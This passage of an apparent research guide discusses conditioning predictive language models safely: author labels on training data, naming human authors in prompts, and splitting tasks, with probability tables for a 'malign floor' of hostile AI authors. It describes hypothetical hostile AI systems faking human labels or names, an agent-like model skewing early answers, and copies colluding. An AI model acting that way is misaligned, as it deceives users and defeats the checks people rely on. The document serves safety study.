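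The results are mixed. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) reports that tags raised an English–German system's score by 1.88 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Training on the machine-made and human data in separate stages, without tags, scored another 0.82 points higher. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) found no significant gain from tagging machine-made sentences. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), on Meta's multilingual translation system, compared no tags, one shared tag, and separate tags for different sources of extra data, two of them machine-made. Tags helped, and more specific tags seemed to help more.

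A translation model can also learn to supply such a label itself. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) trained one to start its output with a tag for the sentence's original language. The tag was correct for 83% of the training sentences. On new text, the model recognised 89% of sentences originally written in French, but it also classed 51% of sentences that people had translated into French as originally French.

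These experiments show that models can learn from a label on machine-generated text. However, they measured translation quality and did not test whether the label changes which author a model imitates when the request is exceptionally hard.

Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a label on behaviour. They wrote 28,872 stories in which a well-behaved character had a special token for a name. Models trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model when the prompt identified them by that token. The stories, like the team's other fiction, helped much less than its factual-looking documents, but the result suggests that pretraining can attach a kind of behaviour to an arbitrary token. *DebugLM* (2026) gives each training dataset its own tag and trains the model to report the relevant tag whenever a prompt begins with a special token. A user of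 such a model might be able to check whether an answer drew on synthetic data.

Researchers could test author labels by extending the experiment on filtering. They would label the known human and machine pages, deliberately mislabel 0%, 1% or 10% of the machine pages as human, and then request difficult work under the human label. If the odds of an AI author rise in proportion to the error rate, the arithmetic below is a good guide.

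### Where the labels come from

Developers know most about the text they generated themselves. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens that a model wrote by rephrasing web pages. Developers can label all of its prose as machine-written, though the ideas came from the original pages, some of which machines may also have written.

Developers usually lack such knowledge about text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or already has labels. Five other kinds of evidence are available, each with gaps.

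Site and date records are free, and a page that a crawler saved before 2022 is almost certainly human-written. Site names are weaker evidence, since even government sites now contain some AI text, and someone can buy an abandoned domain with a good reputation and fill it with machine text. If only old pages get the human label, the model may learn that human authors stopped writing after 2021, and a request for human work from 2026 would combine a label and a date it has never seen together. The developer therefore needs some recent text that certainly came from people, such as transcripts of live interviews.

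**Detectors** can label any document, but their mistakes end up in the labels. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes language models as weak and biased judges when asked directly who wrote a text, with different models biased in opposite directions. The strongest models of 2026 are much better but expensive to run. When a category is rare, many of the documents assigned to it can also be false positives. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gave 975 documents its highest score for harmful content, but when Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked them, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Likewise, on sites with little machine-written text, a detector would often be wrong when it labelled a document as machine-written.

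A developer could record the detector's score instead of a yes or no. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) resampled training data according to a detector's predictions, which prevented collapse in two small models. With equal amounts of human and machine text, the method beat training on the human text alone. So imperfect scores can be useful, at least for deciding how much weight to give each document.

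Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output and can later test for. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) proposes one for a common type of large model and checks it against text that shouldn't trigger it, including human writing and the output of a different family of models. A watermark test is negative for both. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that a document should be labelled machine-written, but not finding one is only weak evidence that a human wrote it, because many models have no watermark and rewriting can damage one.

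**Signed provenance** uses cryptography to show that the holder of a particular key approved an exact text. Nobody can change a signed article unnoticed, or sign one in a newspaper's name without the newspaper's key. But the signature shows only who vouched for the text, and a newspaper can sign an article that an AI drafted. Copies of the text on other sites also usually lack the signature.

**Author declarations** are reliable when an author admits to using AI, as OpenAI did for its mathematics manuscripts, because few people would falsely claim to have used it. A claim to have worked without AI is much less reliable, since authors may have reasons to hide its use. Checking a text against its named author's style doesn't settle whether AI wrote it. In *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?* (2022), two of three types of authorship classifier attributed machine-written posts to the bloggers whose style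 they imitated, and the generators used are now several years old.

### How much label error a request can survive

A human label lowers the odds of an AI author by a factor that depends on how often each kind of document carries it:

reduction in AI odds = share of human documents with the human label ÷ share of machine documents with it

If every human document has the label and 1% of machine documents have it by mistake, the label divides the odds of an AI author by 100. If 24% of the text is machine-written, those odds start at 0.32. A request for work that is 1,000 times as common among AI documents as among human ones raises them to 316, and the label lowers them to 3.2. The probability of an AI author is then 76%, the same as for an unlabelled request for work that is 10 times as common among AI documents.

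| Machine documents with a human label | Quality ratio 10 | Quality ratio 100 | Quality ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels in use | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |

Labels from a given detector therefore give the same odds of an AI author as filtering with that detector, because the documents labelled human are exactly those the filter would have kept. Labels are better when developers want to be strict, because doubtful documents can be labelled "unknown" and stay in the training data. Suppose developers give the human label only to documents with very good evidence of a human author, which might be 30% of the human documents and 1 in 10,000 of the machine ones. The label then cuts the odds by a factor of 3,000, and the probability of an AI author at a quality ratio of 1,000 falls to about 10%. A filter this strict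 would throw away 70% of the human text.

As with a filter, a label's usefulness depends on the error rate among the best machine-written documents. If 30% of those are labelled as human-written, a human label cuts the odds of a machine author by a factor of only about 3.

Style can also outweigh a label. A predictor might tell AI prose from human prose as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the main test collection. If it did, and label errors were unrelated to style, a label that cuts the odds of an AI author by a factor of 100 would still leave a 75% probability of one, even for an ordinary request.

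Labels may do little against a hostile superintelligence, because a system that could get its text past a filter could probably also get it labelled as human-written. A label based on copies that a crawler saved before 2022 is harder to fake, because the system would have had to exist by then.

### When the model reads the label as part of a prompt

Text labelled "human, 2030" could be a real document from 2030 or a prompt that a user wrote to get a prediction. If the model treats it as a prompt, it may simply write more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think labels make this less likely, because an exact address and date leave fewer explanations for where the text came from. But a model that has learned that people write prompts with invented labels can still infer that it was given one.

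The problem gets worse if the training data contains collections of prompts, because a model that accurately predicts its training data may then treat the request as part of one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing prompts from the data or adding details to the request that rule this out. Developers could also label prompts and chat transcripts as a separate type of document. A request labelled as a journal article would then be unlikely to come from a collection of prompts, provided the developers had labelled those collections accurately.

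A user can check whether the label has any effect by giving the model the same hard problem with a human label, a machine label and no label. If all three answers have the same style and the same kinds of errors, the model is probably ignoring the label. The user can also copy the answer without its label, add the label's opening token at the end, and read the probability the model gives to each kind of author. If the original label were left in, the model might just repeat it.

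## Asking for text by named people and institutions

A user who can't change a model's training data can still name an author in the prompt. "A proof by a mathematician" could come from anyone, including an AI posing as a mathematician. Naming a particular mathematician leaves far fewer candidates, and the predictor may have been trained on enough of her work to predict her notation, her standards of rigour and the problems she chooses. An institution's name is weaker evidence because its staff change, but it still suggests a format, a range of subjects and a level of review.

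### What "ARC Technical Report" changed

In the standard example, Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the bare title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. This time the model wrote an introduction containing the sentence "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem". It also listed what the report would cover, including the current state of the problem and a comprehensive approach with a set of principles.

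The new heading changed the genre to a technical report. Such reports usually open by announcing a result and describing their contents, so the model did both, but it didn't state any of the promised principles or explain how to align an AI. Hubinger and colleagues say that they got a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

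It's also unclear how much of the change came from ARC's name. The heading added both an organisation and a type of document, and the researchers show no transcript with "Technical Report" alone or with another organisation. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 further on human feedback, so it wasn't a pure predictor and may have treated the heading as a request to satisfy. The base model davinci also seemed not to predict a solution under the plain title. The researchers published their first attempt at each prompt, which avoids cherry-picking but leaves only one sample per prompt.

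### How far a name shifts the odds

A name in the prompt lowers the odds of an AI author in the same way as a human label. If a scientist's name is on 1 in 100,000 human papers in a field and 1 in a million machine-written ones, adding it to the prompt divides the odds of an AI author by 10. In the running example, with a 24% base rate and a quality ratio of 10, this lowers the probability of an AI author from 76% to 24%. If machine-written papers carry the name as often as human ones do, adding it has no effect.

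Including a name can make an extreme request riskier. If the malign floor is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that someone in the field did the work is 1 in 100, the hostile explanation has a probability of about 1%. If the prompt names a researcher who had only a hundredth of the field's chance of success, the probability of the human explanation drops to 1 in 10,000. The AI behind the malign floor would fake the name, so its probability stays at 1 in 10,000 and the hostile explanation rises to 50%. An AI that signed its work with random names would rarely pick that researcher, so the hostile explanation would stay at about 1%.

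Naming someone who had a tenth of the field's chance would raise it only to 9%. So a user who names anyone in a difficult request should name the person most likely to have done the work.

### How well models know individual authors

Naming a person in the prompt does little if the model has read almost nothing by that person. Desai and colleagues tested the reverse, showing models a single text and asking who wrote it, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. More than 3,000 people wrote the reviews, and neither the texts nor the reviewers' identities were ever public, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

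Accuracy depended on how familiar the model was with the author. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the authors' names and had it rate its familiarity with each from 0 to 3. It named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but named the writer of under 2% of texts by authors it rated as unknown.

These ratings were a better guide than citation counts to which reviewers the model could identify. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, and it named the right reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. The correlation between a reviewer's citation count and how often the model identified them was only 0.11, so a user who picks a scientist by citations could easily pick one the model rarely identifies.

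The models rely on what people write about as well as how they write. When Fable 5.2 recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited both her fragmentary sentences and her choice of subject. In another test, Opus 5.5 had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem in a new paper. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it named one for 76%. This suggests that the model has expectations about a researcher's ideas as well as their prose, which is encouraging for someone who wants both.

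### From recognising an author to writing as one

A model's ability to recognise an author is weak evidence that it can write as that author, since plenty of readers can spot a favourite novelist's prose without being able to produce it.

In one direct test, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum where each was active, had it write two comments in each user's style, then had the same model guess who wrote them.

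| Accounts | Recognised from at least one imitation |
|---|---|
| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Identified from real comments, but not rated familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Rated familiar, but not identified from real comments | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

So the model's own rating isn't enough for choosing an author. The user should also check that the model can identify the person from real writing. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, the test shows only that they contained cues Opus 5.5 links to the account. A comment that repeatedly mentioned the account holder's favourite subject might pass without resembling anything they would write.

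Studies with human judges give a better idea of quality. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. Experts on his work tried to pick his answer from a set of five and were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models and writers from leading US creative writing programmes each wrote passages of up to 450 words, working from the same material: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers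 then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI's passage. The figures for prompting are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Judged on | Prompting only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| 28 trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
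| 516 college graduates | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| 516 college graduates | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on one person's books seems to move a model much further from machine style than putting a name and 20 excerpts in the prompt. Fine-tuning and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author. The amount each author had published made almost no difference to the result.

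These results are weaker evidence about a model's ability to come up with an author's ideas. The AI passages competed with other people's imitations of Rushdie, not with his own writing, and the prompt had already specified what happens in each passage. A model could win every comparison without being able to predict what the author would write next.

### Ordinary authors and scientists

Models are much worse at imitating ordinary people. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five writing samples from each of 400 everyday writers. The imitations came fairly close in news articles and emails but not in blogs and forum posts, where they tended to sound generic. More samples helped little.

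*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 100 Amazon reviewers. Its measure of stylistic distance separates pairs of reviews by one person from pairs by two people, and most of the six models struggled to get close enough to count as the same writer. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves. Reviewers whose samples were consistent with one another were easier to imitate, while a distinctive style didn't reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) likewise found, with GPT-4o, that prompted imitations didn't fool software that checks whether two texts share an author.

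Scientific prose may be an exception. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, gave three models five passages by each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and had them write new text in each writer's style. Three AI-text detectors missed 10–18% of the imitations, compared with at most 1% of passages written from a plain prompt. They missed 24–29% of the imitations of scientific writing but only 1–5% of those of fiction. The conventions of a scientific paper fix much of its wording, so a model's own habits probably show less.

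This is mildly good news for a user who wants research. But each detector still classified at least 70% of the scientific imitations as machine-written, so a predictor that reads its own output could classify it the same way.

### Whether an expert's name improves the answers

None of these studies checked whether the text was more correct. The closest evidence comes from prompts that assign a role, such as "You are a doctor". In 2024, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models, and found that adding a role didn't improve accuracy overall.

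That result concerns assistants, which already try to answer correctly whatever role they are given. A base model may be predicting a forum user who gets the answer wrong, so naming an expert has more room to help. Gao and colleagues' gain from using a trivia site's address suggests that naming an institution can help too, but they had trained their model on labelled documents, and an address typed into an ordinary model's prompt may do less. One could easily test whether naming an expert makes a base model more accurate, using problems with known answers and prompts that differ only in the name.

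### Choosing a name and building the prompt

1. List people or institutions that could plausibly have produced the work, and prefer those who published a lot before 2022, when machine writing was rare.
2. Check that the model recognises them. Give it real passages from after its training data ends, if there are any, and use the author-line test to read the probability of the right name.
3. Begin the prompt with genuine text by the author of the same kind, such as two earlier papers, and not with a page drafted by an assistant.
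4. Add details that fit the person, such as the venue, the date, the usual co-authors and a plausible title. A date before 2022 helps only if the work was possible then.
5. Ask for something the author could have written, at a length and level they have reached before.
6. Run the same prompt with no name and with a less expert name. If all three answers are equally good, the name is adding risk without adding quality.
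7. Compare the output with the samples to catch copied passages, then add the author line after it and see whether the model now expects an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues warn about requests that the named person would find odd. If someone tried to run a company by having a model simulate an interview with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might notice that his answers were steering a business and conclude that he was in a simulation. His answers after that would be unpredictable. The researchers suggest simulating only situations that could really occur, so a memo the person might have written anyway is a better request than an interview like this one.

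### How a name can mislead the predictor

If a name doesn't fit the rest of the prompt, the model may predict text that accounts for the mismatch, and that text may be worse than what it would have predicted without the name.

| Prompt | What the predictor may infer | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist's name on a proof of a famous conjecture | A hoax, a story or an AI using the name | A specialist's name on a smaller result |
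| A physicist's name above an introduction that an assistant drafted | A forgery or a ghostwritten paper | The same name above the physicist's own prose |
| "An essay in the style of" a famous columnist | A parody or a writing exercise | The essay laid out as the newspaper would print it |
| An invented researcher with a plausible name | A machine-written article | A real name, or none |
| A real researcher's name on a review from late 2026 | A human signature on machine text | The same researcher and an earlier date |

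Names invented by an assistant are a particular risk. Desai and colleagues found that strong models recognise Google's Gemini partly because it gives the people it invents the same few common names. A user who has an assistant make up "a leading expert" for the prompt may therefore add a sign of machine authorship.

Real names are also becoming weaker evidence that a human wrote the text. Of 1,559 recent peer reviews from journals that publish them, Pangram flagged 770 as AI-generated, although each had a human reviewer. A predictor trained on many such reviews would learn to infer little about who wrote a review from the reviewer's name.

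### Consent and impersonation

A model's ability to write like a named author also makes impersonation easier. Gupta and Ishihara point to criminal cases in which offenders sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. They also cite a 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that language models could help fraudsters imitate particular people. Desai and colleagues add that people can't remove what existing models have learned about them, even by deleting their writing from the web.

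Copyright protects authors' words but not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues nonetheless argue that training a model on one author's books to emulate that author should not count as fair use, the exception in US law that allows some unlicensed copying. They suggest that developers block imitations of individual authors other than parodies, or that publishers disclose when an AI wrote the text. Readers in their study often preferred the imitation to a trained writer's work, which is one reason authors might object.

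A user can reduce these harms by asking living authors for permission, or by naming an institution instead when that is specific enough. The name should appear only in the prompt, and the published text should state that a model wrote it. Otherwise readers may blame the person for claims they never made, and the text may enter later training data as another machine-written document under a human name.

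## Splitting a task so that each request stays within human ability

Naming a well-chosen human author does little good if that person could not have done the work. The user can keep a human author plausible by asking for less or by splitting the task into requests that people could have met one at a time.

### Asking for less

A request for more than the model can do raises the probability of an AI author and brings no benefit. Text-davinci-003 could not have solved the alignment problem under any prompt, so a more convincing prompt could only have made the implied author more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues accept that asking for too much often does bring out a model's best work. But a request pitched at the model's actual level would bring out the same work with less risk, and they suggest a way to find that level:

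1. List several requests for the same kind of work, from one that the predictor would find likely to one that it would find very unlikely.
2. Start at the likely end and measure the quality of the output for each request.
3. Stop when the quality no longer improves, and use the last request that improved it.

The table shows how this might look for a model that reviews proofs containing planted errors. All the figures are invented, and the malign floor is 1 in 10,000.

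| Review that the prompt describes | Chance that people wrote it | Probability of a hostile author | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student's notes | 1 in 2 | 0.02% | 41% |
| A journal referee's report | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 55% |
| A leading specialist's report | 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| A joint report by ten leading specialists | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 63% |
| A report, finished in a day, that finds every error | 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 62% |

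This user should ask for the leading specialist's report. The joint report would be about nine times as risky and find no more errors.

The measurements have to be precise enough to show where the improvement stops. With only 100 planted errors, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise from 55% to 63% could be due to chance. With 1,000, it would be about 1.5 points.

A strong model's answers might keep improving all the way down the list, so the user also has to stop when the chance of human authorship gets close to the floor. In the table, someone who accepts a 1% risk would stop at the leading specialist even if the joint report were much better.

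Hubinger and colleagues call the line where requests match a model's full ability the "capability elicitation frontier". While models are weak, any request on that line is safe, because they have no dangerous ability to bring out. Once models pass the level of a median human, simply asking for their best stops being safe. Careful prompts might extend the safe range to what the researchers call "max human", meaning anything a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. Beyond that, they know of no safe way to get the work from a predictor by conditioning.

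There is a lot of useful work between those two levels. One proposed example is a predictor that imitates a single researcher who is well-rested and in a good mood. People work much better on their best days than on their worst, so a long series of one researcher's best days could add up to more than that researcher would normally produce, and no single day's work would suggest an AI author.

Decision transformers make it easier to control how good an output the user requests. These models predict a score before writing the text that earns it, so the user can fill in a moderate score instead of asking for the best possible output. But a user who enters a score far above any in the training data is asking for much more than the model can do, and the researchers think this makes such models more dangerous when used carelessly.

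### Breaking a task into parts

Reviewing a 60-page proof shows how a task can be split. A complete and reliable review by tomorrow would be a very unusual document, since a referee might take months. If the proof consists of 40 lemmas (intermediate results) and a final theorem, the user could make 43 requests instead:

- For each lemma, a specialist's notes on whether its proof is right, assuming all the earlier lemmas.
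- Notes on whether the authors always apply the lemmas in the form in which they stated them.
- Notes on whether the definitions keep the same meaning throughout.
- Notes on whether the theorem follows from the lemmas.

A competent person could write each set of notes in a few hours. Each prompt contains the original paper and a heading for the notes, so it includes no machine-written text if people wrote the paper. The user then reads all 43 sets of notes and draws the overall conclusions.

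These requests are parallel because none depends on another's answer. In a chain, each request includes the answer to the one before. *EffGen* (2026) describes both arrangements and presents a system for small models that runs independent subtasks at the same time. Many current AI agents use chains. For example, the planner in *OneDayAgent* (2026) turns a long request into an ordered list of subtasks, and the later ones receive the earlier results.

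Planning a study usually involves at least one request that depends on the result of another. Someone who wants to test whether a later school day improves exam results could make parallel requests for a summary of earlier studies, a comparison of ways to measure sleep, and a list of the consent rules for pupils. But the number of schools needed depends on how large an effect the earlier studies found. The user can look up that effect and type it in, or request the calculation for a small, a medium and a large effect at once and choose between them later. The second option takes two extra requests but lets every request run in parallel.

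### How a chain makes the human story less likely

Suppose a user asks a predictor for a year of research, pastes the result into a new prompt as existing work, and asks for the next year's research. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Each further round makes human authorship less likely, while authorship by a hostile AI stays about as likely as before, since an AI that can fake one step can fake them all.

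If people have a 1 in 10 chance of having produced each step and the malign floor is 1 in 10,000, the probabilities are:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that people produced them all | Probability of a hostile author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

After four steps the human explanation is only as likely as the floor, and after five it is much less likely. Five parallel requests would each have stayed at 0.1%. The user could date each step a year after the last to make the human explanation more believable, but the predictor would then expect more powerful AI systems to exist by the end of the chain.

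The size of the penalty depends on what the user passes from one request to the next. In the proof example, the notes on lemma 30 assume lemmas 1 to 29 without describing who checked them or when. Mathematicians often make such assumptions, so the prompt needs no unlikely explanation. Pasting in 29 sets of finished notes, all dated today, would need one, and the model might also recognise the prose as its own. If a chain of requests is unavoidable, the user should pass on only what the next request needs, as briefly as possible.

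Hubinger and colleagues see another danger in chains if the model is more like an agent than a pure predictor. It might choose early answers that make the later ones easier to predict, which would make the early answers less accurate.

Step-by-step reasoning inside a single answer also feeds the model's output back in as input. The researchers think this is probably necessary for competitive results, and people reason in steps too, so it doesn't by itself suggest an AI author. But the prompt has to make clear that a person is doing the reasoning, because good reasoning, like other signs of quality, can suggest an AI.

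### The risk of many runs

Splitting a task lowers the risk of each request but increases the number of requests. If each run has an independent probability p of predicting a bad author, the probability of at least one bad author in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a risk p of 0.1% per run, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of including at least one bad author. On average, the first one appears after about 1/p, or 1,000, runs. The 43 requests for the proof would have a 4% chance of including a bad author, compared with 9% for a single request for a review that people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing. Splitting is safer than that single request only up to about 95 parts, when the combined risk also reaches 9%.

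Hubinger and colleagues explain that the total risk over 1,000 runs depends on whether the 0.1% describes the user's uncertainty or the predictor's. The user might see a 0.1% chance that the predictor attributes every request of this kind to a hostile AI. In that case either all 1,000 runs are bad or none are, and the chance of meeting a bad author stays at 0.1% however many runs there are. If the predictor itself gives a 0.1% probability to a hostile author, each run is closer to a fresh draw, and the chance of meeting at least one bad author is about 63%. The malign floor is the predictor's own probability, so a user who worries about the floor should plan with the higher figure.

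Comparing several answers to the same request can reduce the effect of a bad author. If the user runs each request three times and keeps the majority answer, a hostile author must appear in at least two of the runs to determine the result. At a risk of 0.1% per run, this happens in about 3 in a million requests, so the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 requests is about 0.3%.

Voting has three limits. First, the 3,000 runs are about 95% likely to include at least one hostile output, even though that output will probably lose the vote. Hubinger and colleagues note that voting therefore helps only if a single hostile output isn't catastrophic, as it could be if the text attacked the computer running the model. Second, voting does nothing when the risks are fully correlated, because all three answers then come from the same kind of author. Third, voting needs answers that a program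 can compare. A program can easily compare "Lemma 12 is false" with "Lemma 12 is true", but three research proposals will all differ even if people could have written every one.

### Amplification and factored cognition

The idea of getting strong work by combining many modest answers is older than the predictor problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method that they called iterated amplification. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. It works as follows:

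1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the combined answers, until it can give similar ones directly.
5. The person uses the improved model for harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work. Later the person mostly coordinates. If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of that person. With five subquestions per question and six rounds of splitting, for instance, the team would answer 15,625 questions at the lowest level.

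Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions, and the researchers say that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

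Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied task splitting under the name factored cognition, which its *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reported only informal tests with one user and a plan to try about five people working in isolation. Ought wanted to know how much harder it is to split a task when the people doing the parts can't see one another's work. A predictor answering parallel requests can't see its other answers either.

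Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a predictor can't safely use most forms of factored cognition, because the answers to subquestions go back into later prompts. Amplification also trains the model on its own output. Like other synthetic data, that output adds machine-written text back to a corpus that was filtered to remove it.

They still think that amplification might work. A predictor trained this way might predict what the finished process will produce, which should be no worse than running the process to the end. But if a model at any stage predicts a hostile superintelligence instead, every later model that tries to predict the result of the process will reflect that in its prediction, so one bad prediction could corrupt the whole series.

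### Experiments on very long tasks

Splitting a task can greatly increase how many steps a model gets right in a row. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models wrote out the whole solution in one go, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

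The team gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The team sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other, discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The system made all the moves without an error.

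Their formula shows why voting matters so much:

probability that every step is right = (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Here p is the probability that one answer is right, k is the lead required to win the vote, and s is the number of steps. The formula assumes that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. With 99% accuracy and a million steps, a lead of three gives a 36% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little more compute per step. Compute rises exponentially with the number of steps per call, because votes then count together only if whole sequences of moves match.

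This chain has more than a million steps, but each call passes on only the position of the disks. A short board position contains very little evidence about who produced it, so a predictor working this way would have little reason to infer an AI author from the chain. Meyerson and colleagues also expect, but did not test, that a model that sees only one tiny step is easier to audit and has less opportunity to cooperate with other copies in doing harm.

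The researchers supplied the plan, so the experiment tested only whether models can carry it out. Users of a predictor often want the plan itself. The researchers have also tried having models split the task, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

Splitting a task into single steps also works badly when a few steps are much harder than the rest. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini got most steps right nearly every time, but from n = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting made no difference on those steps, because most of the votes went to the same wrong move. A model given only the current position also can't detect an earlier mistake.

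Their remedy was to look ahead when several answers for the next move disagree. The model works out eight moves from the current position and from earlier ones, and the system votes on the overlapping predictions. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the mistake. With this method o4-mini solved the puzzle up to n = 13, which takes 195 moves, while single-step splitting failed beyond n = 11. Wrong answers still get through when they are unanimous, because they don't trigger the look-ahead.

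Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly struggle with different steps, and they suggest combining models. A user who worries about hostile authors could similarly compare answers from predictors trained on different data, such as one with a 2021 cut-off and one with recent data. These two predictors would be less likely than two runs of one model to infer the same bad author, though nobody has tested this.

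None of these experiments measured whether splitting a task keeps a model imitating a human author. They used models trained as assistants and scored only whether the moves were right.

### Tasks that resist splitting

Some problems have no independent parts. *Lifeworld Analysis* cites Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems have to be "nearly decomposable", like a building whose walls keep activity in one room from affecting the next. It also describes Gerald Sussman's 1975 work on plans for stacking blocks, which classified the ways completing one subtask can interfere with another. Similarly, a proof can be wrong because two lemmas, each correct on its own, use a word in slightly different senses. The proof example includes a separate request to check for that kind of error only because mathematicians know to look for it.

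*An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) measures how far a problem can be split. It draws a graph in which each unknown is a point, and connects two points if some rule involves both. The problem splits well if the points fall into small groups that overlap only a little. The standard measure, treewidth, is 1 for a simple chain of unknowns. It is 49 for 50 unknowns that each depend directly on all the others, and no useful split exists in that case. The measure requires all the unknowns and rules in advance, so it suits a timetable better than a research question whose central idea nobody has had yet.

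A user who doesn't know how to split a task can ask the predictor for a plan that a human research group might write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this for alignment research. People can produce such a plan much more easily than the finished work, so asking for it is safer. But people divide work into parts that suit people, and different parts may be easy for the model. If the prompt asks a predicted person to divide the work to suit an AI, that request is evidence that AI systems are involved, which the user was trying to avoid.

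Errors in a split task also build up. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps in long tasks depend on earlier ones being correct, and how the options for recovery shrink along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still cites the million-step approach as evidence for splitting tasks and checking for errors locally, but adds that simpler fixed procedures sometimes work better.

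The most serious practical objection is that splitting may not compete with giving the whole task to a stronger system. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A thousand one-month studies run in parallel may also never find what one team would in ten years, because each year of a long project builds on the last. Hubinger and colleagues expect other groups to use the same models with less care, which leaves little time for a slow method. An ordinary user who wants a proof checked would probably do better to give it to an assistant that writes openly as an AI, and check the answer. Splitting makes most sense when the user has a specific reason to want a human author, can compare or check each part, and can do without the few parts that nobody manages to split.

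## What to do when the task is beyond any human author

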